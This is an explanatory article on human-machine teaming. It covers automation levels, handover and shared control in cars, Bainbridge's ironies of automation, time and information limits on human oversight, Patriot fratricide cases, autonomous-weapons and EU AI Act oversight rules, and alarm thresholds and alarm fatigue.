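# Human-machine teaming and operator handover: when a semi-autonomous system should notify a person, and how control is shared

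## How people and machines divide control

A semi-autonomous system does part of a job itself and relies on a person for the rest. Examples include cars that steer themselves on motorways, airliners on autopilot, many robots, some weapons, and software agents that manage calendars or write code. An operator is anyone who controls the system, supervises it or must be ready to help it, such as a driver, a pilot, a clinician or a worker at a distant desk. Human-machine teaming is the study of how people and machines should divide the work, and much of it concerns when the machine reaches its limits and a person has to intervene.

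In a handover, control passes from machine to person or from person to machine, and only one of them holds it at a time. For example, a car driving itself at 130 km/h might detect road works 400 metres ahead that its software cannot handle. The car covers 36 metres every second, so it will reach the first cones in about 11 seconds. It could sound a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume control, and release the steering once the driver has hold of the wheel. If nobody responds, the car needs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure that usually ends in a controlled stop.

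The designers could also choose shared control, in which person and machine act on the same controls at the same time. The driver would steer past the cones while the car added a light force to the wheel, nudging it towards the middle of the temporary lane. Engineers still disagree about whether shared control or control by handover, also called "traded control", suits driving better. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the question as a debate.

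Systems also differ in whether they need a person's permission to act. Suppose the car can get past the road works by changing lane. If the driver must press a button before it can move over, there is a human in the loop, meaning the system cannot act until a person decides or approves. If the car changes lane by itself while the driver watches and can stop it, there is a human on the loop. If the driver does nothing, perhaps because they have fallen asleep, the car stays in its lane in the first case and changes lane in the second.

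### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing control between people and computers comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Sheridan and Verplank reviewed how people operate remote undersea vehicles that search for and recover objects, and asked how much of the control a computer should take over. Their scale has ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the person. Later authors usually quote a reworded version from 2000, which the table paraphrases.

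| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
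| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop, and level 6 puts the human on the loop. At levels 7 to 9, the person can intervene only if they find out in time and the action is slow enough to stop after it has begun, so the label "on the loop" overstates their control over fast actions.

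The ten-level scale remains in use, and Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) call it canonical in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. They discuss a personal assistant, built on a language model, that has access to its user's calendar and email. Such an assistant might reasonably move a routine appointment by itself but should ask before cancelling an important meeting. The first decision is level 7 on the scale and the second is level 5. A level therefore describes a decision, and calling a whole system "level 7" leaves out most of what a designer needs to know.

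### Four functions, each with its own degree

Most of the ten levels concern choosing and acting, but someone first has to notice the road works and understand what they mean. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed that designers separate four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and set a degree of automation for each, from low to high. Two common safety systems in cars show why this separation is useful.

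| Function | Collision warning | Automatic emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: radar or camera measures the gap and the closing speed | High: the same |
| Analysing it | High: the computer estimates the time to collision | High: the same |
| Deciding | Low: the driver chooses whether to brake, swerve or ignore the alert | High: the computer selects braking |
| Acting | None: the driver presses the pedal | High: the computer applies the brakes |

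With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a collision warning system and an automatic braking system both calculate that a collision is 3 seconds away. They can use the same sensors and code for this calculation, in which case they make the same mistakes. If the radar mistakes a metal sign for a stopped car, the warning system makes an unnecessary noise, but the braking system stops the car unnecessarily in traffic. If the danger is real and the driver does not react to the warning, only the braking system helps.

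Experiments suggest that the choice of which function to automate also affects the operator. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews this research and concludes that automation is most useful, and least likely to leave people unaware of events, when it helps them understand a situation. Automation that completes a whole function, from collecting data to acting on it, leaves people least aware of what is happening and most vulnerable when the machine is wrong. Automation that advises on decisions falls between these two. It can help if people can easily see the basis for its advice, but it may also bias them.

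### The driving levels

Road vehicles have their own scale of automation, set out in standard J3016 from the engineering body SAE International. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish the levels by who watches the road and who is the fallback, meaning who must act when the system can no longer cope.

| SAE level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
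| 0 | Warns or intervenes for a moment at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives under set conditions | System | Driver, when asked |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | System | System |

At Level 2, the driver in the motorway example should already have seen the road works and be slowing down, whether or not the car detects them. At Level 3, the driver may be reading, and the takeover request has to draw their attention back to the road. A Level 4 car must get through the road works or stop safely without help.

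The driver's legal duties change between Level 2 and Level 3. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers the approval of Level 2 systems, the driver remains responsible throughout and must watch both the road and the system; only Levels 3 to 5 may permit the driver to disengage from driving. According to the regulation, a Level 2 car may be unable to follow every traffic rule in every country, and the driver's continued involvement is meant to make up for this.

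Systems with the same level number can differ in ways that matter. A collision warning and an automatic emergency brake both count as Level 0 because neither drives the car for any length of time, but only the warning leaves the braking to the driver. The numbers also mean little to car buyers, who are often confused about what their vehicles can do. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". That wording is clear at Level 2 (driving) and Level 4 (riding), but awkward at Level 3, where the person rides until the takeover request and drives after it.

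### The dispute over levels

Critics make a more basic objection to all such scales, which is that they encourage designers to treat people and machines as interchangeable, as if a task could move from one to the other without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, made this objection to the lists engineers used to divide tasks between what "men are better at" and what machines are better at. They argue that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, and that a list of who does what cannot capture these changes. Even a simple collision warning gives the driver the new job of judging whether the alarm is genuine.

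Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, extend the objection to levels of autonomy. They point out that "autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, because failure would have been so expensive, and a large team of engineers directed them in detail. A machine with much freedom and little competence is dangerous. A single number for autonomy cannot distinguish these two cases. The paper also cites the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the US Department of Defense, which urged the department to abandon the debate over definitions of levels. In the board's view, a mission consists of many changing functions, some running at once, and people and machines may divide the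 work differently for each.

David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who had both helped to develop scales of this kind, answered the critics in 2018. The National Academies summarise their reply in four points:

- Levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, by showing the ways in which person and machine can divide a given function.
- They let researchers vary automation systematically and measure its effects on people's workload, performance and awareness of the situation.
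- They need not be fixed, and can change while the system is running.
- Designers have to decide how much to automate in any case, and levels make that decision explicit.

The third point resolves part of the criticism. In some US Air Force fighters, the pilot flies normally until a crash into the ground is imminent, when an automatic system takes over the controls. The level of automation thus changes in flight, and the system has saved several lives. The charge that levels treat people and machines as interchangeable is harder to settle. In experiments, people's awareness and workload vary with the level of automation, which is close to Dekker and Woods's argument that automating a task changes the work that remains.

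Researchers still dispute how well a level predicts those changes. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved. According to the National Academies, later research shows that intermediate levels improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough to solve the problem. Studies also commonly find that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study realistic simulators of industrial plants, doubt that this trade-off holds for operators in complex workplaces, and they note that Kaber accepts that existing models may describe such operators poorly. Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey (2020) defend the trade-off, citing the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate during an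 operation. This evidence suggests that a level is useful for recording who does what, but designers who want to know how operators will perform should test them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Whatever scale designers use, they face a problem that the psychologist Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider people unreliable try to remove them by automating whatever seems possible. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody worked out how to automate. A recent example is the Level 2 driver who must cover for gaps in the car's handling of foreign traffic law. The leftover tasks usually amount to watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

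Operators need skill to take over from an automatic system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting quickly and with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An expert who has spent long enough watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice. If the process starts swinging after the operator takes over, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. People also take over mostly when something is already wrong, so the task then requires more skill than usual.

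Knowing what the system is doing at the moment of takeover is a separate problem. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. A car is simpler than a refinery, but the driver at the road works has only seconds to understand the situation.

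People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If a company installs a computer because the computer makes better and faster decisions than people, no person can check those decisions as they are made. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

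Her paper argued from other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, and it reported no new experiment. Later research has generally supported it. The National Academies list her ironies among the general findings of the field, alongside Endsley's "automation conundrum", which holds that the more reliable and extensive the automation, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over.

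One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and the National Academies cite later studies in which periods of manual work helped people keep their skills. Where manual control isn't possible, operators can practice on simulators, but these can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Written procedures don't cover such faults either. Companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on their intelligence to handle whatever the instructions omit. *The ironies of human factors (2025)* argues that the human factors profession tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though its own training, procedures and automation would rarely succeed if people did not adapt them to circumstances. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may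 require the largest investment in training because its operators get so little practice on the job.

She also gave a rule for when to rely on a person, based on how fast a failure develops and whether the process can be stopped. If stopping is easy and cheap, the machine should stop itself. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. A person can do this if the process allows several minutes for thought. With less time, thoroughly practised responses may keep the process stable while the operator works out what is wrong. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. Where that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised not building the process.

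## Choosing the person's role

Bainbridge's rule is that the machine has to deal with any failure that develops within a few seconds. Designers also have to decide what the person does the rest of the time, and they have four main options.

| Role | What it demands of the person | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Judging every proposal | The machine waits | A software agent asks before cancelling a meeting |
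| Supervise with a veto | Watching throughout and catching errors in time | The machine goes ahead | The driver of a Level 2 car |
| Stand by to be called | Staying reachable, then working out what is happening | The machine needs its own fallback | The driver of a Level 3 car |
| No part in real-time control | Setting limits beforehand and reviewing results | The machine carries on within its limits | An airbag |

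Approval becomes unworkable when requests arrive faster than a person can check them. Suppose a software agent sends 40 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to check properly. That is 80 minutes of work every hour, so the person will either hold the agent up or start approving requests without reading them.

A veto doesn't delay the machine, which makes it attractive to designers. But silence counts as consent, so the result is the same whether the supervisor agrees or has looked away. People on standby can do something else, but they know little about the situation when the machine calls on them. An airbag must inflate within a few hundredths of a second, so people can exercise judgment only in advance, when engineers set the trigger, and afterwards, when investigators examine crashes.

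### The feasibility test

A role is feasible only if the person has enough time:

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

A car that changes lane by itself to avoid road works might announce the move three seconds ahead. The driver might need one second to notice the announcement, two to check the mirror, half a second to decide and half a second to take hold of the wheel. A veto would then take four seconds and come one second after the car has begun to move over. The designers could announce the move six seconds ahead, which leaves two seconds to spare, or make the car wait for approval. They should also base the warning time on slow drivers, because one based on the median response time would be too short for half of all drivers.

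The available time depends on the person's role. An approver has until the opportunity passes, for instance when the gap in the next lane closes. A supervisor has from the first visible sign of an error until its effects are irreversible. A person standing by has the time budget, which runs from the takeover request until the system can no longer handle the situation.

The person needs information beyond the machine's conclusion, as well as enough time. A driver who looks in the mirror may see a motorcycle that the radar missed. A remote worker whose screen shows only the car's conclusion, "lane clear", cannot discover that it is wrong, however long they have. The useful information may also be about purposes, such as which meetings matter to the owner of a calendar.

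If the person has useful information but too little time, designers can slow the machine down or have the person set a rule or limit in advance. If the person has time but no information of their own, requiring their approval delays the decision without checking it. They are also poorly placed to answer for a decision they cannot assess, although an organisation might still want a named person to do so.

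### When adding a person makes results worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether a person and a machine together do at least as well as either alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

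People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. Across the whole collection of experiments, the combination beat the better of the two where people were stronger than the AI, and fell short where the AI was stronger. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

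The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where participants chose among given options, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing, it did better by 0.19, but the uncertainty range included zero and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. The pattern was similar, with the combination beating people alone by 0.53 and falling short of the better partner by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than the earlier one, but their margins of error overlap, so the difference does not establish that the problem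 has grown.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, which a designer needs for comparison when considering whether to add a person to a working machine. Where experiments included this test, AI improved people's results most when it was better at the task than they were, and it outperformed people mainly in decision tasks. Combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these links as hypotheses, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages can justify testing a particular arrangement but cannot predict how it will perform.

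Simple arithmetic shows how a conscientious reviewer can do harm. Suppose a machine gets 95 decisions in 100 right. The reviewer corrects three of its five errors but also overrules 5% of its correct decisions, which is nearly five. The pair gets about 93 right. In general, a reviewer improves accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. In this example, w must stay below about 3%. If the machine improves to 99 in 100 and the reviewer still catches 60% of its errors, w must stay below 0.6%. Better machines therefore need reviewers who intervene more selectively. The formula counts all errors equally, though, and a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if the errors they catch are the disastrous ones.

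### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Reviewers can also fail by intervening too little. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground, destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

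Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad and that the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft also did not respond to an electronic request for identification, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired.

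A minute was enough time for the crew to press a button or refrain, but to reject the classification they needed a reason to doubt it, and they had few ways to find one. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. If the threat had been real, waiting could have killed them. The crew had the authority to refuse, but the arrangement failed the information half of the feasibility test and left them little time to get the information they lacked.

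After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept launchers on standby, where they could not fire, to prevent another mistake. In the F/A-18 case, the computer reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. Because the system was in automatic firing mode, it fired as soon as they were ready. The officer's order was in effect the decision to fire, and it left almost no time for a veto.

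The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance, found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. This design suits a heavy missile attack, when people could not keep up. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training. These other changes matter as much as the added authority, because a stronger veto would not have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado identify it.

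### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy on such weapons is in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It distinguishes weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This is roughly a human in the loop.
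- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is a human on the loop, and the definition contains a time test of its own.

A weapon of any type must be designed so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. A commander can exercise this judgment in advance by choosing the weapon, the area and the period in which it may operate, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level suits every situation. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the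 phrase has no agreed definition, and the right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail.

The directive does set some testable conditions. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the system. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for urgent military need. This requirement does not apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. The exemption is understandable, since such attacks leave no time for individual approval, but it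 removes the extra review from defences in which the operator's veto is most likely to be nominal.

Approval given in advance can become outdated before the system acts. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the original approval covers a search for individual tanks nearby. The commander approved the attack based on information that is now outdated, and the drones have newer information than the commander did.

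The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Officials were still revising the directive in late September, after the deadline had passed, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders have few examples of what it considers appropriate.

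NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers separate targeting guidance from April 2026. The guidance describes a future move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then supervise actions instead of approving them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

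International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, have not settled the matter either. In September 2026, US and Russian diplomats removed a draft agreement's requirement that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which also relays Washington Post reporting. They also removed a requirement for predictable and reliable operation.

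The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. The general laws of war still apply to these weapons, but no dedicated treaty specifies what role a person must play in using them.

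### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

For civilian systems, the European Union has tried to define what a supervising person must be able to do. Article 14 of its AI Act, a law passed in 2024, applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and must enable the people in charge, as far as is appropriate, to:

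- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice in place of one's own check;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not generally prescribe one of the four roles. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule in policing, migration and border control.

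Article 14 covers both halves of the feasibility test only indirectly. It requires a means of stopping the system but does not set a minimum time that a person must have to use it. A provider could fit a stop button that nobody can reach in time, and whether that breaches the law would depend on how "effectively" is interpreted. Measuring how long overseers take to detect and stop a realistic error would help a designer show compliance.

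The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act excludes military systems, and cars and aircraft remain under their own safety rules.

### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew Level 3

Two carmakers recently changed the driver's role. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems in Germany that let the driver read or watch a film in slow motorway traffic. Both withdrew them in early 2026, when Mercedes revised the S-Class and BMW revised the 7 Series.

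Mercedes and BMW abandoned Level 3 because they considered the technology expensive and usable in too few situations, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). At launch, BMW's version cost 6,000 euros and worked only up to 60 km/h, on motorways with separated carriageways, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving*. Mercedes's version worked up to 95 km/h. BMW's chief executive, Oliver Zipse, said in March that the company would return to higher levels of automation when they became commercially viable, according to GMT8 Press' *BMW temporarily abandons L3 level autonomous driving* (2026).

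Some engineers have long held that the main difficulty with Level 3 is the handover. Google came to this view after it lent employees cars with an experimental motorway system in 2013. Cameras recorded them using their phones, putting on make-up and falling asleep when they were supposed to be watching the road. John Krafcik, who led Google's successor company Waymo, said in 2017 that people who had lost track of their surroundings found it hard to take over. The company dropped the product and concentrated on cars that never need a driver to take over.

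Handover may have contributed to the costs and limits that Mercedes and BMW complained of. Neither company gave it as a reason, though, and the withdrawal is not evidence that their drivers failed to take over. If a driver needs ten seconds to return to the task, a car travels 167 metres in that time at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The faster car must therefore detect trouble from further away or cope with it alone for longer. A system that can do this reliably is close to one that needs no driver, but its buyer must still stay available to take over.

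Both companies have turned to "Level 2+", an industry name for more capable partial automation. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW's new system allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the cost of its Level 3 system. The car changes lanes once the driver confirms the move with a glance, and the driver supervises everything else. The new system can drive at more than twice the speed of the Level 3 system because it no longer has to give a distracted driver time to take back control.

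## Deciding when to alert a person to a threat

A driver supervising a car or a nurse responsible for several patients cannot constantly watch every reading, so designers add alerts to draw attention to possible threats, such as a stopped car or falling blood pressure. The designers must decide how much evidence of a threat should trigger an alert and what information it should give.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

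Engineers describe the choice of trigger with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. Each time a system checks for a threat, there are four possible results:

| | Threat present | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| System alerts | Hit | False alarm |
| System stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

The system combines its measurements into a score. A collision warning, for example, might calculate the score from the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed. Threats tend to score higher than harmless situations, but the scores overlap. A car slowing to turn off the road can produce the same readings as one about to block it. Designers choose a threshold, and the system alerts the person whenever the score exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more threats but causes more false alarms. To reduce both missed threats and false alarms, designers need better sensors or software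 that distinguishes threats from harmless situations more accurately.

The timing of an alert involves a similar compromise. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on forward collision warnings, Jones explains that an earlier warning gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary. Five seconds before a possible crash, the car ahead may still turn off or speed up. Two seconds before, the danger is much more certain, but the driver may no longer be able to avoid it.

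### When an alert is worth giving

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a threat is present, given what the system has measured. Let c be the cost of a needless alert, and m the loss that a timely alert prevents. If the system alerts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c, because the alert is needless with probability 1 − p. If it stays silent, the expected loss is p × m. An alert is therefore worth giving when

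p × m > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + m)

If a timely warning prevents 99 times as much harm as a needless warning causes, the system should alert the person whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 1%. If the two harms are equal, it should alert them only when the probability exceeds 50%.

The value of m covers only what the alert itself prevents. It is small if the driver would have braked anyway, or if the warning comes too late to help. The value of c includes the interruption and any harm from an unnecessary reaction, such as braking sharply in traffic. It should also include how a needless alert affects people's responses to later ones, which is much harder to estimate.

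### Why most alerts are false

The base rate is the share of a system's checks in which a threat is present. When it is low, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. For example, suppose a system detects 99% of threats and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless checks, and a threat is present in one of every 1,000 checks. In 100,000 checks, it detects 99 of the 100 threats and raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900 checks. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is 99 out of 5,094, or about 1.9%.

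Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) explained in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings precede one, even if the detector is sensitive and its false-alarm rate is low. They added that experience with other technologies shows that false warnings put drivers off.

For half the alerts in the example to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% while the system still caught 99% of threats. That would require a much better detector, because raising the threshold on the existing one would also make it miss more threats. The table shows this effect, assuming that the scores for threats and for harmless occasions form two bell curves of equal width. The last column counts each needless alert as 1 and each missed threat as 99.

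| Threshold | Threats detected, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% | about 5,100 |
| Middle | 92 | about 510 | 15% | about 1,300 |
| High | 81 | about 100 | 45% | about 2,000 |

The c/(c + m) rule selects the middle threshold, which has the lowest cost even though 85% of its alerts are false and it misses eight threats in every 100. Requiring most alerts to be true would raise the cost, and so would requiring the system to catch nearly every threat. The calculation assumes, however, that people respond to every true alert no matter how many false ones they have heard.

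It also treats all false alarms alike. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, where the system classifies a situation as hazardous but the driver does not. A driver who hears a warning as a car cuts in can see why it sounded, whereas a warning on an empty road only gives the driver reason to doubt the system.

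### Compliance and reliance

People respond to an alerting system in two ways, which Meyer calls compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting on an alert. Reliance means taking no precautions while the system is silent, for instance by attending to something else.

In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are true, and reliance on how often silence is justified. The low-threshold system in the table is silent in 94,906 cases, and only one of them involves a threat. Its users would have good reason to relax when it is silent and to doubt its alerts. If people kept the two judgements separate, false alarms would weaken only compliance, and misses would weaken only reliance.

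Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while also watching a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. The gauge failed in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and three groups had an aid that spoke an alert:

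- One aid made no errors.
- One caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms.
- One gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

The researchers told the students what kind of error to expect. After a true alert, students with the perfect aid responded in 0.41 seconds on average, and those with the miss-prone aid in 0.37 seconds. Misses had not made the second group doubt the alerts they heard. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds taken by students with no aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first.

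Misses weakened students' reliance on the aid, as expected. Students with the miss-prone aid kept checking the gauge and caught 95% of the failures the aid missed, but their joystick control suffered. False alarms also weakened reliance, which the simple theory does not predict. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. But during those silent periods, they still controlled the target worse than students with the perfect aid.

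Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may damage trust in the whole system. Eye-tracking also supports the finding that false alarms divert attention. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, participants flew simulated drones with aids that were right 60% of the time. Frequent false alarms drew their eyes towards the instruments the aid was monitoring and away from their other tasks.

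These results do not mean that designers should always prefer misses to false alarms. In the student experiment, 40 of the 72 alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid were true, a far higher share than a collision warning could usually achieve. Missing a gauge failure also had little consequence for the students, whereas failing to warn of a collision can kill someone. The experiment is better evidence that c is larger than it looks, since false alarms slow people's responses to true alarms and distract them even when no alarm is sounding.

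### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff who work with frequent alarms for years can develop alarm fatigue, a loss of sensitivity that leads them to respond late, inadequately or not at all. In adult intensive care, devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, according to earlier research cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026). More than 80% of alarms require no clinical action.

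Many of those alarms are accurate. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites research in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false. For example, a patient's heart rate may cross the limit for a few seconds and then recover, setting off an accurate alarm that requires no action from the nurse. Better sensors would not prevent these alarms. Only different limits or a short delay would.

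When alarms become more frequent, staff slow down less in responding to serious alarms than to minor ones. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. Confirmation took one second longer for every 128 extra alarms per hour if the alarm was high-severity, and for every 4.8 extra if it was low-severity. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms by letting the others wait. However, the study measured only how soon somebody confirmed each alarm, and staff may be slower in busy hours for reasons other than noise.

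Silencing an alarm can make this selectiveness dangerous. In an interview for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), a nurse described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm, so staff noticed the drop late. They resuscitated the patient, who recovered less well than they had hoped.

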